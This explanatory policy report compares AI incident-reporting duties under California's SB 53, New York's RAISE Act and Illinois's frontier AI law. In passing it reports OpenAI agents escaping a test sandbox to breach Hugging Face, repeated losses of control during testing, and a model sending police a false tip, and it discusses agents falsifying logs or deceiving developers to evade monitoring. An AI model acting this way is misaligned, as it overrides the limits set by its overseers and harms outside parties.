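# State and Federal AI Incident Reporting in the United States: Duplication, Gaps and Conflicting Definitions

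## What an incident report is for, and how state and federal reporting can fail to fit together

An AI incident report is a notice to a public authority that an AI system has caused, or could have caused, harm or a loss of control. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and nuclear plants have reported incidents to governments for decades, but the practice is new for general-purpose AI, the kind that can write code, answer questions and operate a computer. According to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), only China, the European Union, South Korea and California had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025.

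New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes alongside California's. All three apply to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In October 2026 three federal agencies added a voluntary reporting channel, and members of Congress have proposed several bills. Several authorities may therefore have an interest in the same event, and no single rule divides the work among them.

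### Why governments collect incident reports

The most urgent reason to report an incident is emergency response. If an AI agent is attacking a water utility, someone has to warn the utility, cut off the agent's access and find out what else it has reached. The report must arrive within hours, at an office that can act, but it need not explain much. Legislators often set shorter deadlines for more dangerous incidents. The European Union allows 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). A fast notice is of little use to an office without staff to handle it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic,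 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond.

Learning from failures takes longer and requires many more cases. Investigators want to know why a safeguard failed and whether it has failed elsewhere. Near-misses (events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one) are as useful for this purpose as disasters, and far more common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

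The people who know most about a near-miss are often the people who made the mistake, so confidentiality matters a great deal. Wei and Heim's main example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation, but NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details from reports. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railroad regulator set up a similar program, also run by NASA, only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part. Confidentiality alone is evidently not enough to get companies to join. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily as airlines have, because they compete hard and guard technical details.

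To enforce the law against a company, a regulator needs a report that names the company, establishes what it knew and when, and can serve as evidence. Reporting to enforcers may also change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful.

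| Purpose | Useful deadline | Suitable recipient | Who should see the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Hours | An office that can act at once | Responders and anyone in danger |
| Learning | Weeks or months, with room for analysis | A body without power to punish | Researchers and other developers, without names |
| Enforcement | Short enough to preserve evidence | A regulator or prosecutor | Investigators, courts and perhaps the public |

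Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems serve both learning and enforcement, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet. Hoefer (2026) makes the same point about AI developers in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A candid report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Those details would help prevent the next incident, but they would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded reports from discovery, the procedure by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The survey did not measure their actual reporting.

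The tension has limits, since a government can evidently compel a report without using it against the person who made it. European aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and does not punish people for reporting, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) offers this arrangement as a model for AI. Deadlines are even easier to reconcile. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for the most severe incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and the findings later. This would also meet much of the Frontier Model Forum's objection that hurried deadlines produce unreliable reports, since the objection concerns deadlines that assume a finished analysis.

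### The five parts of a reporting duty

Any law that requires reporting has to settle who reports, what triggers a report, when it is due, who receives it, and who may see it afterwards. Two laws that differ on only one of these points can still work badly together.

The state frontier laws require the developer that trained the model to report, but a user, a hospital or a hacked company may know of the harm first. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining mandatory reports from organizations, voluntary reports on matters outside the mandate, and reports from the public. They found that voluntary reporting alone had left many gaps in American health data. A legal duty does increase the number of reports. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers,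 which are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's main database.

The trigger for a report is the event, or the developer's knowledge of it, that creates the duty to report and starts the deadline. If legislators set the trigger too low, the receiving office gets too many trivial notices. If they leave it vague, companies can argue that they don't have to report. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that told the federal road safety regulator that certain problems were not safety-related, and one of those manufacturers later recalled vehicles over the same problems. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

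The main dispute is whether near-misses should trigger mandatory reports. The Frontier Model Forum would leave them to voluntary channels, to keep the mandatory reports few and meaningful. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research center GovAI, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory. The Forum's members would have to file the extra reports, so its advice calls for some caution, although Wei and Heim share its worry about too many reports. The railroads' experience counts against relying on voluntary channels alone.

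A reporting deadline has a length and a starting point. Dixon and Frase note that federal regulators give banks 36 hours to report a cyber incident and credit unions 72 hours. The starting point can matter more than the length. In July 2026, an Anthropic model being tested sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline counted from the event would have expired about two months before Anthropic knew about the tip.

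A regulator that receives incident reports can act on them, but companies may trust a regulator less than another recipient. Wei and Heim add that regulators have a motive to avoid collecting reports if a long list of failures would make them look bad.

Other agencies, courts, journalists and rival developers all have some claim to see an incident report, and legislators can give access to some and not others. New York exempts these reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Such an exemption does not settle whether officials in another state can read the reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

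A law can settle all five parts and still produce little knowledge. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

### Duplication, gaps and conflicts

A coordination failure is a fault that arises between authorities, even where each authority's own rule is sensible. It takes three forms.

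*Duplication* means that one event leads to several reports. For example, an AI agent disables a hospital network, and its developer has to describe the same facts on separate forms for California, New York and a federal agency. Cybersecurity is the standard American case, with at least 45 reporting requirements spread over 22 federal agencies. Wei and Heim argue that such fragmentation makes the data hard to combine. Having one developer repeat the same facts mostly adds work, but a second report from a different witness can be useful. In the longer 2025 version of their article, Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that someone else had already filed.

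A *gap* means that a serious event goes unreported. For example, a model might escape from a test environment and copy itself to a stranger's server, but no law would require the developer to tell anyone because nobody was hurt. In a similar real case, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI reports that California officials considered the event below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

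A *conflict* means that two authorities define or time the same event differently. For example, one state counts the theft of a model as an incident from the moment it happens, while its neighbor counts it only once the thief has injured someone. Conflicts are a nuisance to developers, and they also make national data harder to compile. Dixon and Frase describe how states each adopted a national list of serious medical errors in their own way, which made the results hard to combine into national figures. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions from classification schemes. A database can use several classification schemes at once, since they are used to answer different questions, but a legal definition determines who has which duties, so differences between jurisdictions cause friction until someone reconciles them.

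Dixon and Frase would prevent these problems with a common set of minimum requirements, which the federal government or another central body would prescribe and each agency would adapt. Wei and Heim expect that different purposes may need separate systems. The two proposals are largely compatible, because authorities can share definitions and data fields while collecting reports separately. But Dixon and Frase were writing in March 2024, before any state had a frontier AI law. How a common minimum can fit around the state statutes now in force is a question of constitutional law.

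### What federalism allows

States have general power to pass laws protecting the health and safety of their residents. Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, but one of them, the power to regulate commerce between states, covers products sold nationwide. Both can therefore regulate an AI developer at once. When state and federal law conflict, the Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority, and it displaces the state law. This is called *preemption*.

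Preemption is express when Congress writes it into the statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains, and implied when courts infer it from the statute's structure and purpose. Courts may infer it when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs a federal goal, such as a uniform national system. The revised *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) lists obstruction among the grounds the Supreme Court has accepted. A developer can usually file two reports, even on different deadlines, so impossibility would be a weak argument against a state reporting duty. An obstruction argument would depend on what Congress was trying to achieve. Voluntary federal guidance gives a court little basis for finding preemption on either ground, because it binds nobody.

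Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. A *federal floor* sets a minimum and lets states require more. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones. A *federal ceiling* forbids states from requiring more. If Congress set a 72-hour reporting deadline, a state could require reports within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. A ceiling prevents duplication more reliably, but it also stops states from requiring reports of events that the federal definition omits. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), none of the three leading frontier AI bills would preempt stronger state laws.

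A federal agency could not order a state emergency office to collect reports for a national system. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), a case about background checks on gun buyers, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal government may not compel states to enact or administer a federal regulatory program.

It is less certain whether Congress could demand copies of reports that a state already holds. According to an article in Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the justices in *Printz* debated laws that only require states to hand over information but did not decide whether Congress may pass them. Some lower courts have since allowed such demands, while the law review article *Can the states keep secrets from the federal government?* argues that judges should forbid them. A state cannot give orders to a federal agency.

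The remaining options are direct regulation of the companies, federal money with conditions attached, and voluntary agreement. A state legislature can prepare for voluntary agreement with a *designation clause*, which lets a state office accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's own report.

### Laws and events, by date

- **2002:** California passes the first state law requiring notice of data breaches.
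- **June 2021:** The federal road safety regulator orders companies to report crashes involving automated driving.
- **March 2022:** Congress passes a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks.
- **May 2024:** Colorado enacts a duty to report algorithmic discrimination, which it later repeals before the duty takes effect.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, the first state frontier law.
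- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents under evaluation break into Hugging Face.
- **October 2026:** Anthropic discloses unintended actions by its models on real websites.
- **October 2026:** Three federal agencies publish voluntary guidance on incidents in which an AI agent breaches its operator's controls.
- **December 2026:** Members of Congress have three frontier AI bills on the table, one of them a discussion draft.
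- **December 31, 2026:** A White House deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors falls due.
- **January 1, 2027:** New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, takes effect.

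## California: a report to the state emergency office within 15 days

California was the first state to require incident reports from developers of frontier models. It did so through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53, a narrower bill that relies on disclosure. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

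The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. Legislators wanted officials to have prompt notice of emerging dangers and evidence for later policy. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check them. Incident reports are one of those means, so how well officials can check companies' practices depends largely on which events developers have to report.

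### Who has to report

A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to train one. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the 10^26 operations, so a company can exceed that threshold by further training a smaller model. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

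Large and smaller developers must both report incidents, but SB 53 sets a penalty only for large ones. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53 itself. The Attorney General might still sue the developer under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

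Only developers have to report. Members of the public may also send reports to Cal OES, but the office only has to review those from developers. SB 53 preempts local rules adopted since January 1, 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so cities and counties can add little that would duplicate the state's requirements.

### The four triggers

Developers must report a *critical safety incident*, meaning an event that meets any one of four triggers. Two of the triggers depend on the term *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

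- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Lawful federal activity does not count, nor does information people could easily find elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage.

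| Trigger | Harm required | Example of an event that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | A thief copies the weights, and nobody has yet come to harm |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An unsupervised agent's cyberattack costs a hospital $50 million and injures no one |
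| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | An agent copies itself to a stranger's server and runs there |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the episode must show materially increased catastrophic risk | A model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception |

Theft and loss of control are therefore reportable only if they cause a death or an injury. A catastrophe can be reportable for property damage alone. Only the deception trigger can cover a near-miss.

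Legislators added the injury condition for theft and loss of control in the bill's last amendments, according to the online guide *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The Act's chapter on whistleblowers contains a second, broader definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, a theft of weights counts even if it causes only property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model. Having two definitions of the same term can cause confusion, but the practical effect is small because developers report under the narrower definition, and the broader one mainly determines which employees the whistleblower rules protect.

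The deception trigger is narrow. A developer must report only if the model used deceptive techniques against that developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In a legal commentary on the Hugging Face breach, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find uncertainty in every part of the test. Deception is hard to establish if it depends on what an AI agent intended, and they consider the requirement of increased risk the hardest to satisfy.

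SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deception itself, so a developer could not rely on it merely because a model was under test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running in July, but Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability.

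Arnold and Llerena mainly object that developers have to know the answers before they report, when the purpose of reporting is to find them. This seems right, since an engineer who discovers that an agent has falsified its logs will rarely know that week whether the episode shows a greater risk of mass death. A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. An office with limited staff has reason to avoid large numbers of minor notices. But the required report is so short that a wider trigger would add little work for developers, as Arnold and Llerena also argue.

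OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information. An injury would no longer be required. The definition would also exclude the theft of a model, unless the theft led to such an intrusion.

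Cal OES cannot widen the triggers itself, because any change to them requires a new act of the legislature. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated," but its built-in review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

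### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, so a company that first learns of an event months later is not late. But SB 53 does not define discovery, and a company may know of an event long before it concludes that the event meets a trigger. For the engineer with the falsified logs, the 15 days could start when she found them or when the company's risk team decided that they mattered.

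If a developer finds that a critical safety incident is about to kill or seriously injure someone, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The authority can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. SB 53 does not limit the choice to state agencies, so a developer whose agent is attacking a water utility might call the FBI instead of Cal OES. The law does not clearly excuse that developer from the 15-day report, so it should probably expect to file with Cal OES as well.

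The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and the theft or loss of control of a model becomes one only after someone has died or been injured. Read literally, the rule does not require a developer to warn anyone that a stolen model is about to cause its first death. A judge might read it more generously, because the Act is to be liberally construed to serve its purposes. Most companies would call the police anyway, but the rule exists for those that would not.

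### What a report contains

SB 53 requires Cal OES's reporting form to cover four items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The developer does not have to identify the cause, the victims, the steps it has taken since or the other authorities it has told. Cal OES may therefore not know that another state or a federal agency already has a report of the same event. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but is not required to, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand more information.

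The report's four items are enough to alert an emergency office but too little to learn much from. Arnold and Llerena list questions they would want answered about the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach, whether similar events came before it and how quickly the company warned those affected. A developer could complete all four items without answering any of these questions.

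### Internal-use summaries

Large frontier developers also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, whether or not an incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives to Cal OES in writing.

The summaries of internal-use risk assessments may turn out to be more informative than the incident reports. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be more capable than their public ones, and often to run with fewer safeguards. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the assessments, and Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this kind can give companies a reason to assess less. SB 53 limits that incentive by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they manage internal-use risk, including the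 risk that a model gets around oversight.

### Who else may see the reports

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets anyone request government documents. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption keeps the documents from journalists and competitors, but not from the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53. The law also does not bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it, so a cautious company lawyer will put as little as possible in the report's "short and plain statement."

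Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, appropriate state agencies and the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 does not require the state or developers to send these reports to a federal agency, so federal officials may never hear of an incident that California has on file. The list of recipients also does not plainly include offices in other states.

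SB 53 does not list the internal-use summaries among the documents the state may pass on, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions in state laws confusing, because internal-use assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility.

### How a federal standard could replace the state report

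SB 53 does contain one device against duplicate reports, a designation clause. It works like this:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this intent to Cal OES. It can revoke the declaration later.
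3. California then treats the developer as complying with its incident-reporting rules, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates SB 53.

Once Cal OES has designated a guidance document and a developer has opted in, the developer breaks state law by ignoring the document, and a large developer could face a penalty. California could therefore make a voluntary federal standard enforceable, but only against companies that chose it. Whether the October 2026 guidance could qualify is a separate question.

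SB 53 does not define "substantially equivalent," and deciding whether a federal standard qualifies would be difficult. Suppose a federal agency required reports within 72 hours and included thefts of model weights that had injured nobody, but left out deception by models. That standard would be stricter than California's on the first two points and weaker on the third. If Cal OES designated it anyway, a developer that met it in full could argue that it no longer had to report deception to anyone. Cal OES would have to examine a federal standard trigger by trigger before accepting it, and revoke the designation if the federal government later weakened the standard so much that it no longer qualified.

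Designating a federal standard could also leave Cal OES unaware of incidents at developers that opted in, unless a federal agency shared them. The federal standard does not have to provide for reports to the state, and SB 53, unlike New York's law, has no rule on copies of federal reports. Cal OES would still receive the internal-use summaries, because a different section of the law requires them.

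Cal OES appears not to have designated any federal standard. Its reporting page listed none in May 2026, five months before the federal agencies published their voluntary guidance. Regardless of what Cal OES designates, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body.

### Reports so far

Developers and the public file through the same secure online portal, which accepts incident reports and internal-use summaries. In May 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to the portal, quoted the internal-use provision and referred readers to the bill for the rest. It offered no guidance on how to apply the four triggers, so a developer unsure whether an agent's behavior counted as deception had to decide for itself.

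The number of reports that Cal OES has received is not public. The best evidence comes from a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, covered by Mission Local. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. If Cal OES has received no reports, either no qualifying incidents occurred or companies failed to report them.

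The state has learned more outside this reporting process. In November 2026 the Attorney General sued OpenAI over the breach under the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. He alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, even after he opened an investigation and issued subpoenas. These are one side's claims, but if the figure is right, dozens of events that state officials consider serious may have required no report under the state's reporting law.

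Cal OES's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed no early filing under *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary goes to the Legislature and the Governor and will contain only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed. With so few companies covered, Cal OES may struggle to include useful detail without revealing whose incident it was. If the summary counts no incidents, legislators will face Bauer-Kahan's question again. Starting on the same date, the Attorney General must produce a similar summary of whistleblower reports, which could help legislators check the incident count.

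## New York and Illinois: nearly the same incidents, a 72-hour deadline

Frontier AI laws take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. A developer that until then had to report only to Cal OES may also have to report the same event to both states. Both copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, with its four triggers, but set a deadline of 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours can also start earlier than California's 15 days.

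### How New York came to use California's definitions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The original version was much tougher. It covered companies that spent more than $100 million a year on computing power and barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

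Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would replace most of it. They would do so through a *chapter amendment*, a second bill containing changes the governor has negotiated with legislative leaders. Hochul proposed a complete rewrite, and the two sides seemed to have reached a stalemate before the leaders strengthened her version, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

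The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original text. It removed the deployment ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk" and the spending test with California's computing and revenue thresholds. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects the closer match with California's law to make compliance easier for companies that operate in several states.

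New York kept its 72-hour deadline, one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

### When the 72 hours start

California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, which SB 53 does not define. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the act on incident reports, a developer has 72 hours from either determining that a critical safety incident has occurred or learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

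The reasonable-belief test makes the deadline harder to put off. If the clock started only when a company determined that an incident had occurred, the company could delay it by ordering another analysis of the logs. Reasonable belief depends on the facts the company already has, so a court could decide that the 72 hours began before anyone at the company had called the event an incident.

When the engineer in the earlier example finds that an AI agent has falsified its logs, California's 15 days might start only once her company's risk team decides that the episode is reportable. New York's 72 hours would start once the facts gave the company good reason to think so. This partly answers Arnold and Llerena's objection that developers have to know the answers before they report. But New York's standard does not make more kinds of incident reportable. If a stolen model has hurt nobody, the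 theft is not reportable in New York either, however strong the evidence.

New York's law joins the two starting points for its 72-hour deadline with "or," so a developer might claim the right to count from whichever came later. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the reasonable-belief test pointless. Illinois avoided the problem by using reasonable belief alone.

A short deadline also means companies will report before they understand what happened. New York requires only the same four items as California, which a company can write in an afternoon, and it does not require companies to amend their reports if they learn more. New York could therefore hear about an incident 12 days before California but might never learn its cause.

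### The new office and its powers

New York's reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whereas California's go to Cal OES, an emergency office. The difference matters less in an emergency because New York copied California's rule that developers must warn the police or another authority of imminent danger within 24 hours. According to Wiley, a developer that has warned the police must still report to DIGIT.

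DIGIT has had little time to prepare. In September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company who will be deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its online portal on November 10, at first only for large developers to register. Companies and members of the public can report incidents once the law takes effect, according to Bot Mutiny. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

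Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the act. The statement lists the company's main owners and three contacts, one of whom must handle inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The filings should help somewhat with incident reporting, because DIGIT will know which large companies are covered and whom to call when it hears of an incident from someone else.

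New York's fines for failing to report an incident, like California's, apply only to large developers.

DIGIT has more freedom than Cal OES to share what it receives. It may send incident reports to other governmental entities, and the statute does not limit these to New York agencies. It may also send them the summaries of internal-use risk, which California's list of shareable documents omits. These powers make Narayan's proposal for a channel between states more practical, because DIGIT is already part of a department that could use the financial regulators' platform. New York exempts reports from its public records law even after DIGIT shares them, but it cannot change the records law of the state that receives them, so DIGIT would need assurances that the reports would stay confidential there before sharing them.

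DIGIT can also write binding rules, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to legislators. According to Wiley, those rules can add reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. DIGIT could therefore require a follow-up report on the cause of an incident and the steps the company has taken since. This would fill much of the gap LaRoche identified in the state laws, though New York's report would then no longer match California's.

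### A federal report with a copy to New York

New York's designation clause works like California's, with one added condition. A developer that follows a designated federal standard must send DIGIT a copy of each incident report the standard requires, at the same time as it reports to federal authorities.

Sending the copy takes the company almost no work, and DIGIT, unlike Cal OES, would still learn of incidents at companies that had switched to a federal standard. If the federal definition were broader than New York's, DIGIT would also receive reports of events that New York's law does not cover.

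The clause may work less well with voluntary federal guidance, because it covers copies of reports "required by" the federal standard, and a company could argue that guidance does not require anything. A federal agency might also restrict who may see a report, and New York's law has no exception for that case. A binding federal restriction would override the state's copy rule, so DIGIT would probably lose access to reports on the most sensitive incidents.

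### Smaller and open models

J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab responded to New York's law in a policy memo, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). They argue that a threshold based on computing power is the wrong test for AI agents because the risk depends more on how much autonomy an agent has, where it runs and which tools it can use. One of their examples is a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto, in which researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

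New York would not require any developer to report the release of such a worm if it used only a small model. The act defines critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models, so the worm would fall outside the definition even if a member of the public reported it. Illinois encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, and this provision does not cover companies that make only small models.

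An open model, whose weights anyone can download, is a frontier model if it was trained with enough computing power, and its developer must report incidents. But the developer cannot see what others do with their copies and may never learn the facts that would start the 72-hour reporting period. Matias and Zhang would therefore extend incident reporting to everyone in the supply chain who deploys a model.

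Their summary of the RAISE Act partly describes the version that legislators first passed. It mentions regular audits and guidance on when a company should not deploy a model, but the amended act contains neither. The mistake does not weaken their case, because the amended act also relies on a computing threshold. A larger objection is that their proposal would extend a duty on a few AI companies to a great many businesses, and DIGIT could not read all the reports without far more staff. Matias and Zhang propose reporting standards and infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, which would help the businesses more than DIGIT.

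### Illinois: the same deadline, two recipients and an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Its four reporting triggers match New York's word for word. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that it has occurred.

In Illinois, the developer must report to both the state Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Only the Attorney General can sue over a missed report, so the law's enforcer receives every report directly. California's Attorney General may have to obtain reports from Cal OES, and DIGIT only has to consider passing them on. Reporting directly to the Attorney General should help preserve evidence, but it also gives company lawyers another reason to write as little as possible.

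Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act on safety frameworks and related disclosures, which requires a framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the act does not require the auditor to check whether the company reported them, although an auditor may well notice a failure to report.

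Illinois also has a designation clause, but it covers the whole act, while the clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting. A developer that follows a designated federal standard counts as complying with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets the standard. The standard must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, so a federal rule that required reports but no audits could replace the state report in California and New York but not in Illinois. Like California, Illinois does not require a copy of the federal report.

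| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (audits from 2028) |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum fine (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
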